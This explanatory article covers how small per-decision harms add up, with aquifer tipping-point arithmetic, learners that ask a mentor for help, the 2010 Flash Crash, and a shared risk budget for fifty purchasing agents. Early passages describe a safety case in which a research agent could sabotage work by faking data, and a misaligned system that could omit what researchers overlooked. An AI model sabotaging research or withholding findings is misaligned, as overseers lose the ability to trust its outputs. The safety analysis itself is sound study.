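Retraining corrects only what the objective measures. Suppose every decision does a small amount of harm δ that the objective leaves out. The omitted harm grows as δT, in proportion to the number of decisions, while the shortfall in Christiano's goal grows only as √T. With δ = 0.01, ρ = 1 and k = 10:

| Decisions | Omitted harm, δT | Permitted shortfall, ρk√T |
|---|---|---|
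| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The omitted harm is small enough at first to go unnoticed, but by the last row it is ten times the permitted shortfall. More training doesn't reduce it, because the system is already doing what the training rewards.

Researchers have proved something similar for learners that use a slightly wrong model. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) considers learners whose predictions of the losses can be off by up to ε. For the linear case, it cites a proof that regret must include a term proportional to εT. Those learners at least observe the actual losses from their actions, whereas a learner whose training signal omits δ has no data that could reveal the error.

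Christiano recognises that nobody can compute the true utilities, because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. So he aims only for a system that does as well as an aligned one, judged by the best estimates available at the time. That is a reasonable standard for a training method, but those estimates can miss slow harms such as damage to an aquifer.

Researchers still use the low-stakes definition. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is a draft *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It considers an AI agent that does research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset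 the data centre. The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, and keep retraining it while it is in use. One danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

The argument is that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and the agent's error rate is too low for it to take that many before the reset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 5,000 actions per run, that 1 in 1,000 is bad and that Z is 50. It then takes 5 bad actions per run on average, far too few for sabotage. Ten runs would produce 50, however, so the argument fails if bad actions can build on one another across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the reset to prevent it. The reset limits a whole sequence of actions, so it offers some protection that a check on each action couldn't.

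They also extend Christiano's bound to ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of answers that are still wrong after training. The added term, ρε′T, grows in proportion to T, just as δT does. Their check on the final paper might also miss errors that are "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful". *Unexploitable search*, a companion proposal, describes how a misaligned system could exploit this gap by giving sound advice on every experiment while systematically failing to mention what the researchers had overlooked.

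### A tipping point at an unknown level

So far the losses have simply added up. To see what a tipping point changes, suppose that the coastal aquifer allows at most 100 withdrawals. One of them will let in seawater and cost 1,000 units, and it is equally likely to be any of the 100. Ignore the value of the water, and take acting well to mean making no further withdrawals. If nothing has gone wrong before withdrawal n, then 101 − n possibilities remain, so

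expected loss of withdrawal n = 1,000 ÷ (101 − n)

| Withdrawal | Expected loss, if no collapse so far | Chance that collapse has already occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 51 | 20 | 50% |
| 81 | 50 | 80% |
| 91 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 99% |

An alarm set at 100 units first sounds at withdrawal 91. There is a 90% chance that the aquifer has collapsed before then, in which case the alarm never sounds. Lowering the threshold to 20 units moves the first warning up to withdrawal 51, but there is still a 50% chance that the aquifer has already collapsed. To protect the aquifer in every case, the alarm would have to be set at 10 units, which would block the first withdrawal.

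Before anyone draws water, each of the 100 withdrawals has an expected loss of 10 units, the equal share it would get under Kagan's reasoning. A risk budget can count that amount in advance. With a limit of 200 units, it stops the pumps after 20 withdrawals, which leaves a 20% chance of collapse. An alarm set at 12.5 units would stop them at the same point, but that threshold is barely above the first withdrawal's expected loss of 10. The alarm would also block every unrelated action with an expected loss of 12.5 units.

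Economists and mathematicians study related problems. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) considers a decision-maker who draws down reserves without knowing where the tipping point is. While reserves are above their historic minimum, the decision-maker runs no immediate risk and learns nothing more about the tipping point. Suppose 40 withdrawals have been made safely from an aquifer, and rain then replaces the water from ten of them. The next ten withdrawals carry no risk, because the aquifer has been that low before. The one after them has an expected loss of about 17, even though the pump does the same thing each time.

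The alarm does even worse when damage takes time to appear. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models catastrophes that follow after a random delay, so past steps may already have set one in motion. For a simpler case, suppose seawater always takes ten further withdrawals to show up. Before withdrawal 91, clean water shows only that the first 80 withdrawals were safe. Any of the next twenty could be the one that ruins the aquifer, and ten of those have already been made. The chance that the aquifer is doomed is 50%, but the expected loss of withdrawal 91 is only 50. Even withdrawal 100 has an expected loss of only about 91, so an alarm set to sound at an expected loss of 100 never does. In Liski and Salanié's model, the best policy can be to stop taking new risks and start again later.

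Now suppose everyone knows that the sixtieth withdrawal will let the seawater in, whichever controller makes it. The first 59 withdrawals add no loss, the sixtieth adds a loss of 1,000, and any later ones add nothing more. The whole loss comes from a single decision, so the catastrophe looks decisive.

This result depends on judging each withdrawal as if the pumping stopped afterwards. Suppose instead that all the other withdrawals go ahead as they actually did:

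- If there are 100 withdrawals, cancelling any one of them leaves 99. The seawater still comes in, so every marginal loss is zero.
- If there are exactly 60, cancelling any one of them saves the aquifer. Every withdrawal then has a marginal loss of 1,000, and the 60 marginal losses add up to 60,000, for a real loss of 1,000.

The same aquifer therefore has one decisive withdrawal, none or sixty, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the others.

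Christiano's low-stakes definition assumes good conduct afterwards. Under that assumption ρ has to be 1,000 here, everything there is to lose, so the setting isn't low-stakes. That would be hard to discover from experience if the tipping point were unknown, because an estimate of ρ from the first 50 withdrawals would be below 20. The notes in *low vs high stakes alignment* describe a similar puzzle, in which 100 preconditions are harmless separately and catastrophic together, and ask whether meeting them should count as a high-stakes failure. By Christiano's formula it should, because meeting the last precondition accounts for the whole loss.

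Under the 2016 definition, the answer depends on what the controller could observe. If its instruments showed that the aquifer was one withdrawal away from collapse, the oracle could mark the transcript as catastrophic. If they showed only its own pump, the sixtieth transcript would look just like the first, and the oracle would have little reason to mark only one of them.

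## A learner that multiplies its chances of avoiding catastrophe

If a single catastrophic decision makes a system fail, the system has to avoid catastrophe every time it acts. Plaut and colleagues turned this requirement into a mathematical objective. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action itself or asks a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows what they would do with that input. The agent maximises the product of its payoffs from all the rounds. Each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable error) in one round, given that none has happened before, so the product is the chance of getting through all T rounds without one.

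The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice people observe whether an accident happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. Because it should become self-sufficient, the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor has to go to zero as T grows.

Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the logarithm of the agent's. For small risks, this is roughly how much higher the probability of catastrophe is with the agent than with the mentor. An agent that copies a reckless mentor therefore has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

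### How small risks compound

Suppose each decision carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe and the agent makes 10,000 decisions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so it has about a 63% chance of causing one, the same as Parfit's reactors on their first day. To keep the total under 1%, the risk per decision has to be about one in a million:

0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99

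For a million decisions, the cap on each one would have to be about one in a hundred million. The right cap therefore depends on how many decisions the agent will make, which a reviewer can't tell by looking at just one.

This arithmetic holds even if the decisions aren't independent, provided that 1 in 10,000 is the risk of each decision given that nothing has gone wrong so far. The chance of a whole sequence is always the product of its conditional chances. Multiplying an average failure rate instead requires assuming independence.

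For example, suppose one controller in a hundred has a faulty sensor. Each decision made with a faulty sensor has a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, and all other decisions are safe. An inspector who can't tell which sensors are faulty would put the risk of any one decision at 1 in 10,000. If every decision independently carried that risk, a controller's chance of disaster over 10,000 decisions would be about 63%. It is actually about 1%, because only controllers with faulty sensors can fail. Survival is evidence of a good sensor, so after 500 safe decisions the risk of the next one is below one in a million.

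Correlation can also raise the total probability of catastrophe. If one of 10,000 withdrawals is sure to cross an unknown tipping point, the total is 100%. A cap of one in a million per decision is safe in all these cases, because the total can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 1% here.

### Why the average is the wrong target

Ordinary online learning aims for an average regret per round that goes to zero, but the total can still grow. Christiano's low-stakes goal, for instance, allows a total loss proportional to √T over T rounds. Suppose an agent's risk of catastrophe in each round is 1/√T. That risk is 1% per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million, but the expected number of catastrophes, if the agent could continue after each one, rises from 100 to 1,000. The agent's chance of avoiding them all is practically zero in both cases, and smaller over a million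 rounds.

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. This requirement compares runs of different lengths, since within a single run the agent can't take back risk it has already taken. An agent that knows it will face a billion rounds has to be more careful from the start than one that knows it will face a million.

### Near-certain catastrophe from tiny risks

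The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that if the mentor's action was right for one input, it is almost as safe for a similar one. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a constant. For example, if a doctor safely ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, it is probably safe to ignore a similar 3.1 mm spot.

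This isn't enough by itself. Their first theorem shows that any agent whose share of queries goes to zero can face a problem in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. Coin flips determine which action is safe, so the agent learns nothing about one section by asking about another. The agent can only guess in the sections it never asks about, and it is wrong about half the time.

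Take L = 1, a million rounds, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections. At least 90% of the sections never get a query, so the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each adds an average risk of 2.5 in a million, which comes to about a 68% chance of catastrophe. The same calculation for a longer run gives:

| | 1 million rounds | 1 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 (1%) | 1 million (0.1%) |
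| Sections | 100,000 | about 32 million |
| Largest risk in any round | 5 in a million | 16 in a billion |
| Chance of catastrophe | about 68% | about 98% |

The largest single risk falls about 300-fold, but the overall chance of catastrophe goes up. A risk cap of 1 in 10,000 per decision would allow all of these choices.

The construction needs far more sections than queries and far fewer sections than rounds. With as many sections as rounds, the risks would be so small that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

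### Asking only about the unfamiliar

The outlook is much better if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is learnable in the standard online model. Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result under either of two conditions:

- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension* d. If the learner finds out the correct action after every round, it can then limit its mistakes to d, however long the run and whatever the inputs.
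- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, a less demanding limit on how many patterns of answers its policies can produce, and the inputs are *smooth*, meaning random enough that an adversary can't aim at exact points.

If local generalisation holds and the mentor's payoffs stay above some positive minimum, the agent's total regret and the share of rounds in which it queries the mentor both go to zero. This is true even if inputs and payoffs depend on earlier rounds.

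The algorithm gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following, much like the weighted experts described earlier. With a small fixed probability in each round, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of the policies that would have acted differently. Otherwise it draws a policy by weight. It takes the action that policy proposes if the mentor has already shown that action for a similar enough input, and asks the mentor if not.

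The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity test keeps each mistake cheap. For inputs described by one number, with L = 1 and constant and logarithmic factors ignored, the bounds come to:

| Rounds | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Total extra risk | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3% |

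The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs get more complicated. With ten numbers per input, the bound allows the agent to ask in about 72% of a million rounds.

### Keeping up with the mentor in an irreversible world

A surgical robot that refuses to operate never makes a fatal mistake, but it is useless. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025) therefore added ordinary reward to the model. The final version appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026 as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The setting is a *Markov decision process*, in which each action affects the agent's next state. Some changes in this setting can't be undone.

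The later paper also changes how the agent is compared with the mentor. In the catastrophe model, regret compares the agent with what the mentor would have done in the states the agent reached, so an agent that has already wrecked its surroundings is compared with a mentor in those same surroundings. The later paper instead runs the mentor separately from the same starting state. For example, if one action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and another leads to 0 forever, an agent that picks the second while the mentor picks the first has a regret of T − 1.

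The main finding is that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Because the agent never sees payoffs, it must be safe for every payoff function that the assumptions allow. The proof uses payoffs that reflect the chance that the agent ends up in different states from the mentor. If the catastrophe regret over T rounds is at most R, the agent loses at most (T + 1)R in reward. With R = 0.01 and a million rounds, the loss is at most about 10,000 out of a possible million.

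According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

### Accumulated risk and accumulated harm

The product of payoffs accumulates risk over many rounds, but it only captures catastrophes that occur in a single round, not harm that builds up across successful ones. Suppose the thousand irrigation controllers make 100,000 draws, and an evaluator correctly finds that no single draw was an irreparable error. Every payoff is then 1, so the product is also 1, which indicates perfect safety even though the draws have together emptied the wells.

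The evaluator could instead treat each draw as a fraction of a catastrophe. If the aquifer is worth 1,000,000 units and a draw destroys 10, the payoff is 0.99999. Multiplying 100,000 of these payoffs gives 0.37, which would mean a 63% chance of losing the aquifer, but that many draws would certainly destroy it. Adding up the shortfalls from 1 correctly gives 1, the whole aquifer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* includes such a sum and interprets it as the "total amount of irreversible damage", and the algorithm's guarantee covers both the sum and the product. But the sum still compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent's regret is zero if the mentor would have made the same draws.

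*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) also adds up losses, and it removes the mentor. The agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 and possibly a huge loss. It starts with a policy that works in familiar situations. The algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to the familiar ones, and only where past results haven't shown that acting is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution.

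They also prove that caution can't always succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, all so unfamiliar that acting on any of them might earn 1 or lose 999. Trying even once could lose 999, and never trying could miss out on 1,000.

Because the inputs are independent, the agent's actions don't affect what it faces later. The model can therefore add up separate losses, but it can't represent a resource that the agent gradually depletes, such as an aquifer.

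### Giving the agent a running total

The catastrophe model can represent such a resource if the agent's input is the share of the aquifer already used, from 0 to 1. Suppose the aquifer holds 100,000 draws and the last one ruins it for good. That draw has a payoff of 0, so the model represents the accumulated harm as a single fatal round.

The main theorem of Plaut and colleagues doesn't cover this case. The mentor draws until the total reaches some level and then stops. The class of such rules has infinite Littlestone dimension, because an adversary can keep choosing totals halfway between the highest at which the mentor is known to draw and the lowest at which the mentor is known to stop. A total that rises by the same amount each time isn't smooth either.

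However, an appendix to their paper gives another algorithm that can learn these rules from a single number, whatever the order of the inputs. It divides the range into buckets, asks the mentor once in each bucket, and repeats that answer for other inputs in the bucket. It splits any bucket that it has used many times, and then asks again. Suppose there are 1,000 buckets, each covering 100 draws, so that the agent asks in about 1% of rounds:

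- If the mentor stops just before the last draw, the agent asks on entering the final bucket, the mentor draws, and the agent keeps drawing without asking again until the aquifer is ruined.
- If the mentor stops with 1% of the water left, the agent overshoots by at most 100 draws. The reserve holds 1,000, so the aquifer survives.

The reserve reduces L. Without it, copying the mentor's action from one draw earlier can turn a safe round into a certain catastrophe, so L is about 100,000. It grows with the number of draws the aquifer holds, and at this size the algorithm's bound would require more buckets than rounds. With a 1% reserve, L is about 100 however small the draws are.

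A running total can therefore make the criterion work, but it has to cover all thousand farms, and each controller's log covers only its own. Giving the agent a separate figure for each farm wouldn't work well, because with a thousand numbers in each input, the bound in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* would allow it to ask for help in about 99% of a million rounds. A single regional meter avoids this problem. The mentor also has to act on the total, because if it approves each draw for being small, an agent that copies it perfectly will empty the aquifer with zero regret.

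Someone also has to know in advance which quantity to add up. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an idealised agent that doesn't need to be told which quantity to track. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing they could be as low as some large negative number. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted future reward falls below a fixed level, and also at random times that become less frequent.

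Ebtekar and Cohen consider events that a program can recognise from the agent's history. They prove that a sufficiently simple event of this kind happens while the agent is in control only if a mentor has already triggered it. "Total withdrawals have passed half a million units" should be simple enough to count, even if nobody thought to track withdrawals.

The mentor can still cross that line, after which the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from crossing it. The guarantee also depends on the agent's history containing the relevant withdrawals. If there are a thousand separate agents and each one's history shows only one farm's withdrawals, the regional total may pass half a million without appearing in any of them.

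## The Flash Crash of 2010: one large order or thousands of small ones

The farms fail partly because no controller can see the regional total. Traders on an exchange can all see the market price, but on 6 May 2010 their reactions to it helped turn a decline into a crash. American share prices fell about 5% in five minutes, with no news to explain the drop, and recovered most of the loss within the next fifteen. Researchers have records of every trade in the market where this Flash Crash began, but they still disagree about whether one decision caused it.

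### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The crash began in the E-mini, a *futures contract* whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Selling futures is a quick way to *hedge* a portfolio, because if prices fall, a gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. In May 2010, one contract represented about $55,000 worth of shares. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which keeps an *order book* of offers to buy or sell that nobody has accepted yet. The number of contracts in those offers is the market's *depth*. When few buyers are waiting, even a moderate sale uses up the best offers and pushes the price down to the next ones.

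The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staffs released joint findings on 30 September 2010, which appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled traders all day on 6 May. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, said in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

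At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. It used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. This was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long, bought some of these contracts at first. Arbitrageurs bought others and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. After a few minutes, the high-frequency traders began selling too, often to one another, so the same contracts changed hands repeatedly.

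This mattered because the selling program set its pace by trading volume. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume to 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared.

By 2:40, buy orders remained for only about 15,000 contracts. The steepest fall in price began a minute or two later, and by 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, about 1% of the morning's depth. At that moment the exchange's *stop logic* paused trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can set off the next. The stop logic is triggered when a chain of these orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could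 place or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The worst prices in individual shares came after that. Firms that usually stand ready to trade shares told investigators that they suspected faulty data because prices were moving so fast, or that they had hit their own loss limits. Many cut back or stopped trading, which left some sellers with almost no buyers. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, went from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and back to nearly $40 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Procter & Gamble was down about 36% at one point, as Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told the Senate. The Dow Jones index of thirty large companies was down about 9% at its lowest and closed down 3.2%.

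Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices that differed from the 2:40 price by at least 60%. The exchanges cancelled these trades, which the SEC found in 286 securities in an early count. Smaller price differences didn't qualify, so anyone who had sold at half the 2:40 price kept the loss. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started.

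The losses fell well short of a catastrophe, and the programs were simple algorithms, very different from today's AI agents. The case is still useful because the records show, second by second, what thousands of automated traders did.

### One culprit or none

People drew opposite conclusions from the joint report. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". In *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, a WatersTechnology columnist was disappointed that the regulators had traced the crash to a single trade. In the terms used here, Chilton described an accumulative event and the columnist described a decisive one.

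CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the seller, whose 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. During the steepest three and a half minutes, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales, and more than half of its order went through while the price was rising. Waddell & Reed made a similar case in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, adding that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

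These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The day's volume includes every contract that traders bought and sold again seconds later, whereas Waddell & Reed was selling contracts that somebody had to keep. Its low share in the worst minutes could also result from its program's rule of selling 9% of the previous minute's volume. If trading doubles from one minute to the next, that amount is only 4.5% of the current minute's volume.

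A better objection is that the order's individual sales didn't line up with the moves in the price. Berman replied that investigators had known this from the start. They found that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that the effect took several minutes to spread.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined those other traders in *The Flash Crash*, using trade records from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts that day or on the three days before. While the price was falling, investors reducing their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought, far more than the high-frequency traders were going to absorb. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price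 fell further.

Yet the fast traders were behaving normally. Their buying and selling was related to price changes in much the same way during the fall as on the previous three days. A per-action safeguard that compared each trade with a program's usual behavior would have been unlikely to block any of them. Slower market makers did change their pattern. The regulators' account drew on an early version of this study, so the two aren't independent evidence.

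### The trader in his parents' house

In 2015 the American authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. He was *spoofing*, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel so that others see supply or demand that isn't real. On the day of the crash, his program kept several very large sell orders a few price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program modified its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

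Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* puts his illegal gains at at least $12.8 million, from conduct between 2009 and 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to a year of home detention after having spent four months in jail. In a separate civil case, the court found that he had contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders, a much weaker finding than that he caused the crash.

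Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They measured how the price moved in the five seconds after changes to the order book on 34 days. Adding 2,400 sell contracts at the depths Sarao typically used was associated with a fall of about 0.0135 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percent, compared with a fall of about 500 in the crash. This is good evidence that such orders have little effect in a normal market. It is less conclusive for an afternoon when buyers were vanishing, and they accept that they can't rule out that some trading programs detected this kind of imbalance and withdrew from the market.

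### Would it have happened anyway?

The crash counts as decisive only if it wouldn't have happened without Waddell & Reed's order, and nobody can rerun the afternoon to check. An article in Nautilus argues that the market was fragile, and points out that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. If so, the order wasn't enough to cause a crash by itself. It could still have been necessary, just as a town below a full reservoir may be safe until someone opens the dam's floodgates.

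Aldrich and colleagues used a simulation to study the question. One agent stands for ordinary traders and mostly acts at random. Two high-frequency agents follow the same rule. If the price has fallen by at least two steps over two periods, they sell to everyone offering the best price and then quote a lower one. They do the reverse when it rises. Because they share this rule, one price move sets off both agents, much as a shared signal does with the simulated AI purchasing agents discussed in the next section.

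To represent the large order, Aldrich and colleagues made the ordinary agent sell in 54% of its trades instead of 50%, and reduced its offers to buy by a similar amount. They ran 100 simulations for each setting and counted a run as a crash if the price moved by more than 5% within about a minute.

| Chance that an ordinary trader acts next | Crashes without the large order | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|
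| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

At 70%, the order doubles the number of crashes, so roughly half of the crashes that occur with it would have occurred without it. At 10%, most of them would have. The order matters less as ordinary traders leave, and their leaving results from many separate decisions.

The agents are deliberately crude, so these aren't estimates for the real market. But they do show that knowing how close the market already was to crashing at 2:32 would settle the dispute. Aldrich and colleagues think the market may have been so near a critical point that any of millions of actions could have set off the fall. The large order would then resemble the withdrawal that happens to let in the seawater. *The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers suggestive evidence of another weakness, a breakdown in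 the arbitrage that normally links futures with shares. When that happens, a large seller can rely only on buyers in one market.

The answer also depends on what counts as a decision. Waddell & Reed decided once to sell 75,000 contracts without regard to price, and somebody at the company could have questioned the instruction. The exchange, however, received a long stream of small orders. The average E-mini trade that day was about five contracts, and at that size the sale would have taken 15,000 trades. A reviewer checking the trades one at a time would have seen thousands of ordinary sales.

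### Three levels of protection

CME Group checked orders individually before they could trade, using credit controls and limits on each order's size and its distance from the market price. The company reported that all of these controls worked as designed, and nothing in the regulators' account contradicts this. The sale got through because it was split into small orders. A limit inside the selling program, such as an instruction to stop once the price had fallen 2%, could have worked better because it would have covered the whole sequence of orders.

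Many trading firms had similar limits on their own trading, but these took effect at different times and in different ways. Berman compared the result to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but as many firms stopped, they removed the buyers that others were counting on.

Regulators therefore moved some of the protection to the level of the individual stock. Within months of the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused all trading in a stock if its price moved 10% or more in five minutes. Berman favoured refining this into *price bands*, which forbid trades outside a set range but let other trading continue. Bands respond to the combined effect of all orders, so splitting a sale into small pieces doesn't get around them. He also warned that bands treat the symptom and may not address the cause.

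The last level is a market-wide halt, or *circuit breaker*. The 2010 version didn't trigger, even with the Dow down 9%. According to IEX (2020), an American stock exchange, the consensus afterwards was that it should have. The exchanges lowered the thresholds and switched from the Dow to the broader S&P 500. Under the current rules, as summarised by the legal news site JD Supra, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The 2010 crash would probably have crossed the 7% threshold.

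### The halts of March 2020

The new thresholds were first triggered at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Market-wide halts had occurred only once before, in 1997. The law firm Sidley reports that prices rose slightly after each halt, but on the first three days they then fell again and closed lower than when trading stopped. On the fourth day, the index closed down more than 5%.

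Halts might make things worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops, which economists call the *magnet effect*. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade body, found instead that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, Global Trading reported. On average, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed, according to Investment Executive, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found similarly mixed effects, with more volatile prices immediately after reopening, but higher trading volume and buyers returning to the stocks that had fallen furthest.

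We can't judge from the closing prices whether the halts worked, because the two falls had such different causes. In 2010 no bad news justified the crash, so the price could recover once buyers had a few seconds to return. In 2020 investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, which a pause couldn't change.

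## Fifty purchasing agents that each stay within their limits

A pause in trading can stop further losses, but it doesn't undo earlier trades. A firm that lets AI agents spend its money faces the same problem, because it may be too late to reverse the purchases by the time anyone adds them up.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a firm with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. An agent can spend up to $50,000 per order, and a rate limit restricts how often it can buy. The firm as a whole can tolerate a loss of $250,000 in a trading day. Then a supplier's prices jump, and an alert makes buying immediately the sensible choice for every agent at once.

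The simulated day has 1,000 time steps. Normally each agent has a 1-in-2,000 chance of proposing an order at each step, so the fleet proposes one about every 40 steps. For 50 steps after the alert, the chance rises to 1 in 20, so the fleet proposes an average of 2.5 orders per step. That makes about 125 orders in those 50 steps and 24 in the rest of the day. A typical order is worth $15,000. The firm recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so it loses $3,750 on a typical order, which is 1.5% of the loss it can tolerate.

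With only the cap and the rate limit in place, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs. They averaged $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance, on roughly $2.4 million of orders, although every order was within the rules.

Ten agents together stayed within the firm's $250,000 tolerance, but 200 agents lost 9.7 times that amount and 1,000 agents lost 48 times. The loss per agent is about $12,000 in each of the larger fleets, so on average the firm passes its tolerance at about 21 agents, even though no agent behaves differently at that point.

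### One order on a shared ledger

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a risk budget that covers the whole fleet. Trusted software keeps a ledger for each *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agents act. This is an *aggregate safeguard*, a check on a running total, a whole sequence of actions or a population of systems. Each order goes through four steps:

1. The software estimates how much the firm will lose on the order after any recovery. It uses a cautious figure that the real loss exceeds only one time in twenty. In the simulation this charge is 52% of the order's value.
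2. It adds the charge to those already on the ledger. If the total would exceed the budget, it refuses the order.
3. Otherwise it reserves the charge, and the agent can place the order.
4. When the order completes, the software confirms the charge. If the order falls through, it cancels the reservation and frees the money.

For example, say the budget is $250,000, the charges so far come to $236,000, and an agent wants to place a $20,000 order:

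0.52 × $20,000 = $10,400

$236,000 + $10,400 = $246,400

The order fits, so the software reserves $10,400 and the purchase goes ahead. Another agent then proposes a $15,000 order with a charge of $7,800. That would bring the total to $254,200, so the software refuses it, even though the order is well below the $50,000 cap and would have gone through a minute earlier. A $6,000 order would still fit.

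The software has to check the balance and reserve the charge in a single operation. Otherwise two agents could both see $236,000 on the ledger, conclude there is room, and together overspend. The software also has to set the charge itself, because an agent controlled by an attacker could describe a final payment as refundable.

With the ledger, losses stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 0.48 times that amount. This average follows from the prices, since a full ledger of $250,000 covers about $481,000 of orders, and the firm loses a quarter of that, or $120,000.

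A simpler method would give each agent a fiftieth of the budget, or $5,000 of charges a day, which is enough for one order of about $9,600. This limit would block more than half of all orders, even on days when most of the other agents buy nothing. A shared ledger lets a busy agent use budget that the others don't use.

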